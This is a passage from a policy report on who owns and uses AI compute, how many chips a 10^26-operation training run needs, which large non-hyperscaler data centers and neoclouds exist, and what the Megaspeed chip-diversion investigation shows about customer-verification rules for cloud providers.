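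### Why the two measures differ

Most of the gap between 29% and 44% comes from chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Epoch AI finds that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own TPUs. Nvidia's revenue doesn't include those TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned around 60% of Nvidia's chips, leaving around 40% outside.

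Leaving AMD and Huawei aside for simplicity, suppose that Google's and Amazon's own chips made up 27 of every 100 H100-equivalents in the world, and Nvidia's the other 73. The hyperscalers would own all of the 27 and 60% of the 73 (about 44), for a total of 71. This matches Epoch AI's figure of 71% for their share of the whole stock.

According to Nvidia's accounts, buyers outside its Hyperscale category supplied 41% of data-center revenue over the two fiscal years to January 2026. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that 40% of Nvidia compute is outside the five hyperscalers, but the match is weaker than it looks because the share would be 48% using the older version of Nvidia's table.

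Timing explains some of the rest. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year was new, and 2025 was also the year outsiders bought the least relative to the hyperscalers. Outsiders' share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 48% in fiscal 2025 to 36% in fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock therefore dates from close to the outsiders' low point.

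Later purchases have probably raised the share of Nvidia's chips owned outside the hyperscalers, though not by much. Nvidia sold $272 billion of data-center products in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, 44% of that to outsiders. Adding those sales to the previous two years' sales raises the outsiders' cumulative share only from 41% to 42%. The true increase is probably a little larger, because a dollar bought more compute in 2026 than in 2024.

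It is uncertain whether the hyperscalers' share of all AI chips has risen or fallen. It could have kept rising if Google and Amazon have been adding their own chips faster than Nvidia's sales have grown. Sales of TPUs to companies other than hyperscalers would lower it, and Nvidia's figures would not include those chips. Epoch AI credits every TPU sold up to the end of 2025 to Google, but it plans to revisit this because Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, was preparing to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

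The stock includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally in earlier years and all of Huawei's chips. Nvidia's recent revenue, by contrast, includes little from China. The company assumes no data-center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the current quarter, which is reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The 44% therefore mostly covers sales outside China, while the 29% includes Chinese compute that American rules on cloud companies could not reach.

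Chips may also take weeks or months to start running after they are sold. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished servers must then reach a data center. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then if the delay averages one quarter, and only 12 million if it averages two. The delay slightly raises the hyperscalers' share in the ownership figures, because Epoch AI counts their chips from the date of sale but counts most of xAI's only once they are running.

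### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. The estimates cover research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | Compute used, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
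| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI itself |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmest because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic probably leave out the copies of their models that cloud companies run for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks would add about a quarter to each figure.

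The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the compute then in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The rest goes to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems, and fields such as biology and robotics. Much of the compute outside the hyperscalers is probably used for such work, which a rule on frontier training would not need to cover.

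OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Together they account for 2.9 million of the five leading developers' 6.1 million, nearly all of it from outside providers. The other three account for 3.2 million, mostly on chips that they or their parent companies own, although Meta began renting some compute late in 2025. On these figures, about half of the five developers' compute had no outside provider that could refuse the work. Most of that half was inside Google and Meta. SpaceXAI, the only one of the five that owned its chips and did not belong to a hyperscaler, used a tenth of the total.

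The hyperscalers' 71% share includes compute they use themselves, which can be roughly subtracted using the same data. According to Epoch AI, Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which leaves about 2.5 million for its own use. Meta owned 2.3 million and rented none of it out. Subtracting these two amounts leaves at most 47% of the world's compute that the hyperscalers could have been supplying to others. The real figure must be lower, because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their own chips, and Google's cloud half includes running its own Gemini models for business customers.

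Other owners add some of this back. CoreWeave's chips alone accounted for about four percentage points. All the neoclouds together would add more, but how much depends on the uncharted "Other" category.

A company can also become a compute provider by renting out chips it already owns. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had used for its own models, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. These chips count as outside the hyperscalers both before and after the deal, and neither Epoch AI's ownership data nor Nvidia's sales would show the change.

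The biggest change of this kind may come from growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. If the two companies had a fifth of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have two-fifths after two and a half years. As long as they rent, their growth increases the share of compute that someone else can cut off, even if the hyperscalers' share of ownership falls. But both companies have shown interest in owning chips, which would have the opposite effect.

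## How large a cluster must be to matter

The third premise of the argument for on-chip controls is that some of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers sit in clusters large enough to train a leading model. If they were spread across thousands of firms with a few hundred chips each, none of those firms could train one, and a regulator concerned only with frontier training could ignore them all. Most rules define "large enough" by the number of operations in a training run, which has to be converted into a number of chips.

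### From operations to chips

The formula for estimating a customer's compute also works in reverse:

*number of chips = operations ÷ (peak speed of each chip × average utilisation × time)*

A cluster would need about 32,000 H100s to reach the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 16-bit precision, an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14 per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/32,000 of the threshold.

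The next table changes one assumption at a time. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, and the H20 is a weaker one that Nvidia designed to sell in China under the export rules.

| Assumption | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations on H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 32,000 |
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 |
| One year | 8,000 |
| 8-bit precision | 16,000 |
| B300s | 13,000 |
| TPUv7s | 14,000 |
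| H20s | 215,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 |
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 |

An owner with only 8,000 H100s could reach the threshold by training a model for a year, but the model's methods would be a year old by the time it was finished.

The rows for other chips use 8-bit speeds to convert to H100-equivalents. The conversion also holds at 16 bits if a chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. At that ratio, a Rubin cluster rated at 32,000 H100-equivalents would need more than twice as long as 32,000 H100s for the same run at 16 bits.

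### Who owns the large sites

Epoch AI tracks big AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. According to projections in its June 2026 table, 46 of the sites would hold at least 32,000 H100-equivalents by early December. The hyperscalers own 32 of them: Google has 16, Microsoft six, Meta five, Amazon three and Oracle two. Six other companies own nine, and Epoch AI names no owner for the remaining five.

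A September copy of the dataset on the website Globaia (2026) has four more large sites outside the hyperscalers. Its estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site is just under 32,000 H100-equivalents, down from 130,000. The total is 13 sites if Zhangbei is still counted. Fluidstack, Firmus and Nscale are neoclouds, G42 is an Emirati AI company, and Cursor makes coding software.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Listed users |
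|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 280,000 | Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 270,000 (projected) | Anthropic, G42 |
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | 250,000 (projected) | None listed |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | 250,000 (projected) | OpenAI |
| Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | 160,000 (projected) | Microsoft |
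| Marble, North Carolina | CoreWeave | 79,000 | None listed |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Nebius | 57,000 | Microsoft (likely) |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 51,000 | OpenAI (speculative) |
| Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 46,000 | None listed |
| Dalton, Georgia | CoreWeave | 32,000 | OpenAI (speculative) |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 | Microsoft |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 32,000 | Alibaba (likely) |

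The 13 sites total about 3 million H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI owns more than half. The figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's late-November update, which ranks it as the largest AI data center in the world. If all of Colossus 2 ran one job at 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^26 operations in about two days.

The owner is a listed user at only two of the 13 sites, Colossus 2 and Zhangbei. Most of the others serve, or probably serve, Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, each of which has an outside provider there. By contrast, Meta is the only listed user of its five large sites. As with total compute, ownership is a poor guide to which sites lack an outside provider.

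The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 10^27 operations, equivalent to running 320,000 H100s for 90 days, only one of the 13, Colossus 2, still qualifies, compared with seven hyperscaler sites.

The five sites without a named owner could change this. One of them, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, was the fifth-largest AI data center by power in Epoch AI's ranking from earlier in November, at 473 megawatts. Another, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, was due to reach almost a million H100-equivalents by mid-November. It is missing from the late-November top five, where the fifth-largest site has only 769,000, so it is either late or smaller than Epoch AI expected.

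### What the count misses

Epoch AI estimated that its table covered 26% of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026. It looks for the biggest sites first, so it has probably missed few of record size, although it says it may have missed a large one outside the United States. Coverage is much worse near 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually includes only sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more at full size, with a lower minimum outside the United States.

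A frontier-capable cluster can draw far less power than that minimum. CoreWeave's Dalton site holds 12,750 B300s, almost exactly the number in the worked example, and draws 28 megawatts. Epoch AI happened to include it, but a company could build three such clusters on one American campus and stay under 100 megawatts. Zhangbei has almost the same computing power but needs an estimated 169 megawatts, a figure that rests on Epoch AI's assumption that it runs on less efficient H20s. Better chips make a cluster with a given amount of computing power harder to spot from its power supply and cooling equipment.

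The list is also still growing, from 56 sites in June to 99 by late November, and the newer sites probably include more above the line in both groups. For most sites, Epoch AI expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. Dalton, Sines and Zhangbei could each be above or below the line.

The 5.8 million H100-equivalents owned outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025 could have filled at most about 180 clusters of 32,000. The real number of such clusters must have been well below that, since xAI held a large block of the chips at two sites and many other owners had far fewer than 32,000.

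A data center is not always one cluster, because an operator may divide it among many customers or link several campuses for a single job. Epoch AI calls such linking uncommon and says companies have demonstrated it only below frontier scale. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes another ranking that treats Google's sites around Omaha as one cluster and those around Columbus, Ohio, as another. Counting that way would lower the hyperscalers' count of 32 by a few sites. It would raise the outside count only if an owner linked several sites that were each too small to count alone.

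### How much compute leading models take

A threshold of 10^26 operations may be too high to catch most leading models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how AI companies might agree on limits to development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN quotes him as saying that many took "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the totals include the later stages of training. Training a model with half the threshold's compute would take 16,000 H100s, or about 6,400 B300s, running for 90 days.

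"Most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did, and uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0, which would take 96,000 H100s for 90 days. He also halved his estimate for the Opus 4 models, to about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. These are an outsider's guesses. Kaplan has access to the company's records, but his statement covers only that company. A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing that a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers.

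The final training run also uses only a small part of a leading developer's computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs about $170 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments and running models for customers. A newcomer with 32,000 chips and none of that research would probably train a weaker model, though it might not if it had obtained Anthropic's methods.

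The chips used to improve an existing model can be more spread out than those used to train one from scratch. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's example of three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Separate groups of chips can generate those attempts in parallel. The work of running a finished model is even easier to divide, because each copy needs a few servers at most. An owner who starts from a freely downloadable model can therefore skip the first stage of training, which is the step that most needs a large cluster.

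### Thresholds that rise and thresholds that fall

Regulators have mostly used compute thresholds to find the most capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, and updating them as the technology changes. A fixed threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to raise the threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

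If the threshold rises with the frontier, the compute outside the hyperscalers looks fairly easy to watch. The largest site's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and SpaceXAI is the only company besides the hyperscalers to have owned the largest site. Even at a threshold of 10^26, eight companies own all 13 known sites outside the hyperscalers. Inspectors could visit all of them, and a research group has already found them from public evidence.

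A regulator who wants to control a particular dangerous ability, such as help with building weapons, would instead have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first took 32,000 H100s would take about 5,300 a year later and 900 after two years. An older report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, combined better algorithms with cheaper hardware and estimated that the cost of training to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. The report predicted both that a few companies would dominate the frontier and that abilities would spread quickly behind them.

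Kaplan's figures led backslashN to worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If leading models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters could exploit that progress sooner. Nesov replied that the risk depends on which models are dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

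Small owners may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help only slightly, or even do harm, in small training runs but help much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. A sixfold yearly gain measured on large models could therefore overstate how quickly small clusters catch up. This matters less for the first step down than for later ones, because 5,300 H100s running for 90 days still perform more than 10^25 operations.

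If the sixfold rate did hold for two years, inspection would become a much bigger task. The chips outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025 could have filled more than 6,000 clusters of 900 H100-equivalents, compared with at most 180 clusters of 32,000.

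## Smaller AI cloud companies, and whether they draw customers from stricter ones

Neoclouds own nine of the 13 known non-hyperscaler sites with at least 32,000 H100-equivalents. They rent those chips to other companies, so each of the nine sites has a provider that could identify the user and cut it off. A neocloud can count the servers and hours a customer uses, or disconnect that customer, about as easily as Amazon can. But a regulator may not be able to penalise every neocloud that fails to do so, and some neoclouds may not be able to afford to lose the customer.

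### The main companies

The table covers sites of at least 32,000 H100-equivalents, using each site's late-2026 figures. Some of those figures are projections, including most of CoreWeave's total.

| Company | Based in | Known large sites | H100-equivalents | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | United States | Five, in the US and Norway | 572,000 | Microsoft, probably OpenAI |
| Fluidstack | Founded in Britain | Lake Mariner, New York | 270,000 | Anthropic, G42 |
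| Nebius | Netherlands | Vineland, New Jersey | 57,000 | Probably Microsoft |
| Firmus | Australia | Melbourne | 46,000 | None listed |
| Nscale | Britain | Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | Microsoft |
| Lambda | United States | None | n/a | n/a |

CoreWeave is larger than these sites suggest. It had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of them awaiting installation, so much of its compute must be in smaller or unlisted buildings. Its revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). If rental prices stayed level over that year, the compute it rents out grew about as fast. Epoch AI counts at least dozens of neoclouds beyond the best-known ones.

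Neoclouds differ from hyperscalers most in how they pay for their chips. Microsoft and Amazon can draw on the profits of older businesses, while CoreWeave has to borrow. It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue. Net interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter, or 23% of revenue, and it lost $709 million overall. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business".

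CoreWeave's customers have begun to finance it by paying in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they prepaid $2.1 billion in one quarter, more than the company's operating cash flow, and puts expected prepayments at $9 billion. CoreWeave also has about $132.5 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, roughly ten times its expected 2026 revenue. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, before the company signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta.

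Nebius, which split from the Russian search company Yandex in 2024, also depends on a few large customers. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft for capacity at Vineland. Lambda and Nscale have large Microsoft contracts too.

The companies' home countries affect which rules could apply to them. The know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered CoreWeave and Lambda because they are American providers. It would presumably have covered Nebius's New Jersey site through an American subsidiary, but not Nscale's servers in Portugal unless Nscale was reselling an American company's service.

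### What neoclouds check now

Neither hyperscalers nor neoclouds have a general federal duty to verify their customers, and their published terms are similar. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, like Amazon and Microsoft, forbid unlawful use and require customers to comply with sanctions and export law. These terms let a company close an account when it learns of a violation, but they don't require it to look for violations.

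Large cloud companies of both kinds advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, but neither standard requires a provider to find out who ultimately owns a customer or what the customer is training. For a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor tests a company's internal controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor might examine who can enter the data center and which employees can reach customer data.

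Bare-metal rental is more central to the neoclouds' business than to that of the major cloud providers, and it gives the provider a less precise view of how heavily the chips are being used. CoreWeave built its service around it. Oracle and Amazon also rent out bare-metal servers, so a rule that covered only neoclouds would miss some bare-metal rentals.

How closely a provider checks a customer probably depends more on the size of the order than on the type of provider. A customer can rent a few chips from Lambda or Nebius with an email address and a payment card. A customer who wants thousands has to negotiate a contract, and the neocloud may have to borrow to build the cluster. Its lenders will want to know who the tenant is and whether it can pay for several years, so at frontier scale a neocloud has strong commercial reasons to identify its tenant. But lenders have less reason to care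 who will use the chips once the tenant has paid, which is what export regulators most want to know.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had a tenant that paid billions of dollars in advance. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed may have helped divert restricted chips. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the company to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. It became Megaspeed in March 2023 and an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, who controlled the company and was later its chief executive, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore-registered company, in late 2023.

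Megaspeed has seven subsidiaries in five countries, three of them in Malaysia. Its Singapore office showed no signs of activity when reporters visited in October 2025, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.

#### What it bought, and for whom

Reuters later reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives their total value as US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The records include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-center agreements and loans. The total could include both a deposit and the purchase it paid for, so it may overstate what Megaspeed spent on chips.

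One of its suppliers was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company.

Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power from overseas data centers.

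In both cases, the money works out to about $3.45 million per system. That is far too much for an ordinary eight-chip server but plausible for one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the systems were such racks, the order for 440 covered about 31,700 chips, or between 70,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the deposit related to more than 100,000. Either amount, installed at one site, could perform 10^26 operations within 90 days. Yet Megaspeed owns none of the 13 sites known to be that large. It may have spread the systems over several buildings, put them in a site whose owner Epoch AI has not identified, or never received them all.

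The matching figures also suggest that Apex's deposit covered most or all of the price of the machines. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took a pledge over some of their assets, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The same person said that data-center companies and their customers often make such arrangements. AsiaOne relays a Financial Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged its entire business to Apex. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (about US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

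The records that Reuters saw do not show who used the chips or whether Chinese companies connected to them remotely, and they contain no evidence that hardware reached China.

Whether Megaspeed broke American law depends on what it did. Sending the restricted chips to China without a licence would have violated export law. Renting them to a Chinese company while they stayed in Malaysia was generally lawful until the November 2026 export rule. A third possibility is that Megaspeed was in effect buying chips on behalf of a Chinese company. American rules had restricted such purchases since 2023. A tenant that pays for the machines in advance and holds a claim on the business looks much like a buyer, but many legitimate neocloud customers also prepay, so the financing alone cannot show whether Megaspeed was buying for its tenant.

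#### The investigations

The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official timeline of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and have announced no charges.

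Accounts differ on how the Commerce inquiry ended. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. The Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) relays a different account from the New York Times, in which the inquiry stopped after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators and claimed to have the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials deny that those senior officials interfered in the case or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. Democrats on two House committees asked for the relevant records by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

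Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but acts on breaches of its own law. The investigation into Megaspeed and six people linked to it continues. Singapore has complained that the FBI and the Justice Department gave it only "limited" help despite repeated requests.

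On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four other companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by American export rules, and officials will by default deny applications.

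Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Press reports alleged that Alice Huang helped with smuggling, had links to the Chinese government and had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang resigned in November after those reports and returned 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports or the alleged government links, and China denies the accusations.

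#### Whether Megaspeed was an accountable provider

Megaspeed was legally separate from Apex and sold access to computing, so in principle it could have overseen Apex's use of that computing as a cloud provider would. But to cut Apex off, it would have had to confront a customer that had financed much of its business and held a claim on part of it. The rule proposed in 2024 would not have applied to Megaspeed unless it was reselling an American company's cloud service. American officials could inspect its premises in Singapore only with local cooperation. Their main sanction was to stop future supplies, but the chips Megaspeed already had can keep running.

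### When a customer would move

In 2024 the critics of the proposed know-your-customer rule warned that honest developers would move to foreign clouds. That depends on how the cost of complying compares with the cost of leaving. A customer would gain by leaving if:

*compliance cost > (price elsewhere − current price) × chip-hours + cost of moving*

Complying with a stricter provider's rules involves paperwork, delay and the loss of some secrecy. Moving to another provider involves copying data, adapting software to its network and finding enough free chips. Neoclouds have often charged less than the hyperscalers' list prices, so moving can also save money. Customers who stay with a hyperscaler anyway presumably value its other services or already keep their data there.

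Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the alternative provider charges 10% more, and a thorough check of who owns the customer costs that customer $100,000 in legal fees and staff time.

| Customer | H100-hours | Rental bill | Extra cost elsewhere | Check as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for a week | 1,344 | $3,400 | $340 | About 30 times the bill |
| 500 chips for six months | 2.2 million | $5.5 million | $550,000 | 1.8% |
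| 32,000 chips for 90 days | 69 million | $173 million | $17 million | 0.06% |

The smallest customer would leave to avoid such a check, while the largest would barely notice the cost. At $4 an hour, the bills and price differences would all be 60% higher, so the check would matter even less to the bigger customers. A rule that applied only above a high compute threshold would therefore avoid most of the switching between providers that paperwork could cause. That makes the industry's warning more plausible for the 2024 proposal, whose identity checks had no threshold, than for Egan and Heim's scheme.

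The delay caused by customer checks could matter more than the paperwork. Renting 32,000 H100s costs about $1.9 million a day. If the customer values lost time at that rate, a two-week delay would cost it $27 million, more than the $17 million cost of using another provider. Regulators could avoid most of this delay by letting providers check customers while the cluster is still being built.

A customer who would fail the check cannot fix that with more paperwork, so it will pay a higher price elsewhere as long as the chips are worth it. A rule that drove away only a few customers might therefore drive away the ones it was meant to stop. It would still hinder them somewhat, since they would pay more, wait longer and perhaps settle for fewer chips.

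The chip shortage makes it even harder for customers to leave a stricter provider. CoreWeave has so many unfulfilled contracts that it is unlikely to have 32,000 spare chips for a customer that has just failed a check at Microsoft, and other neoclouds may not either. A rich enough customer can get around this by paying a small company to build the capacity, which may be what Apex did in Southeast Asia.

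### Evidence that customers have moved

The comments on the 2024 proposal were predictions, many of them from companies that would have had to carry out the checks. The Commerce Department never finished the rule, so nobody can compare customers' behaviour before and after it.

The best evidence that customers move in response to American rules comes from Chinese companies. AsiaOne describes a lucrative market in renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which flourished after Washington largely blocked sales of the best ones to China. But a sales ban gives companies a much stronger reason to move than an identity check does. The ban also led these companies to rent chips rather than own them, so they began using outside providers, though mostly ones that American regulators could not easily penalise.

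During the same period, Chinese customers could lawfully rent from American cloud companies. Apex may have preferred Megaspeed because it expected fewer questions there. It may equally have wanted a dedicated cluster, a better price or chips that nobody else could deliver in time. The published records don't show which.

Many Chinese businesses have also opened offices in Singapore, partly to reduce their exposure to tension between the United States and China. AsiaOne notes that this is sometimes called "Singapore-washing". A provider that checked only the name and address on a contract with Apex would have found a Singaporean company, and would have had to check its ultimate ownership to trace it to Alibaba.

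OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also spread their work across several providers, but mostly to get chips. They didn't need to avoid identity checks, since every provider already knows who they are. But their arrangements show that the largest customers can afford to move. If a burdensome rule applied to only some providers, these customers could avoid it by shifting work to the others.

### Whether neoclouds would be easy to regulate

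The same duty could probably cover neoclouds without much trouble. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, five companies own all nine known large neocloud sites, and the listed tenants are a handful of well-known companies. A neocloud can easily identify Microsoft as a tenant, but where Microsoft resells the servers, the duty would have to extend to its customers. A regulator could require these five companies to verify their largest tenants and keep records long before it worked out how to supervise dozens of smaller companies.

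A neocloud with only a few tenants can easily identify them, but it is harder for it to enforce rules against them. CoreWeave owes large interest payments and relies on advance payments from customers, so cutting off one of its biggest customers could threaten its survival. Amazon would also lose money by cutting off Anthropic, but it has other profitable businesses. A neocloud might therefore delay reporting a violation or accept a poor explanation. A law could reduce this temptation by making reports compulsory and letting the regulator decide whether to suspend the tenant.

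Nvidia could help enforce the duty to verify customers, because most neoclouds need its next generation of chips to stay competitive. It has also invested in CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. A government could require Nvidia to sell large numbers of chips only to cloud companies, domestic or foreign, that verify their customers. A neocloud like CoreWeave, which is spending tens of billions of dollars a year on expansion, could hardly refuse that condition.

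The Megaspeed case is the closest thing to a test of this idea, and the result was mixed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records, but by then Megaspeed had been an official Nvidia partner for 19 months. Megaspeed also bought through a server maker, so a refusal by Nvidia would work only if companies further down the supply chain also refused. A company that already has its chips and doesn't plan to grow has less to lose from a refusal.

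Nvidia's commercial interests may also make it a reluctant enforcer. It benefits from having many customers outside the hyperscalers, some of which now design rival chips. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that Nvidia regards this diversification as "a feature of the business". These other customers include newer and more obscure cloud companies, whose owners and customers most need checking. A rule that relied on Nvidia would therefore need penalties for careless sales, and a way to audit the server makers and resellers between Nvidia and the final buyer.

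## Companies that run their own chips

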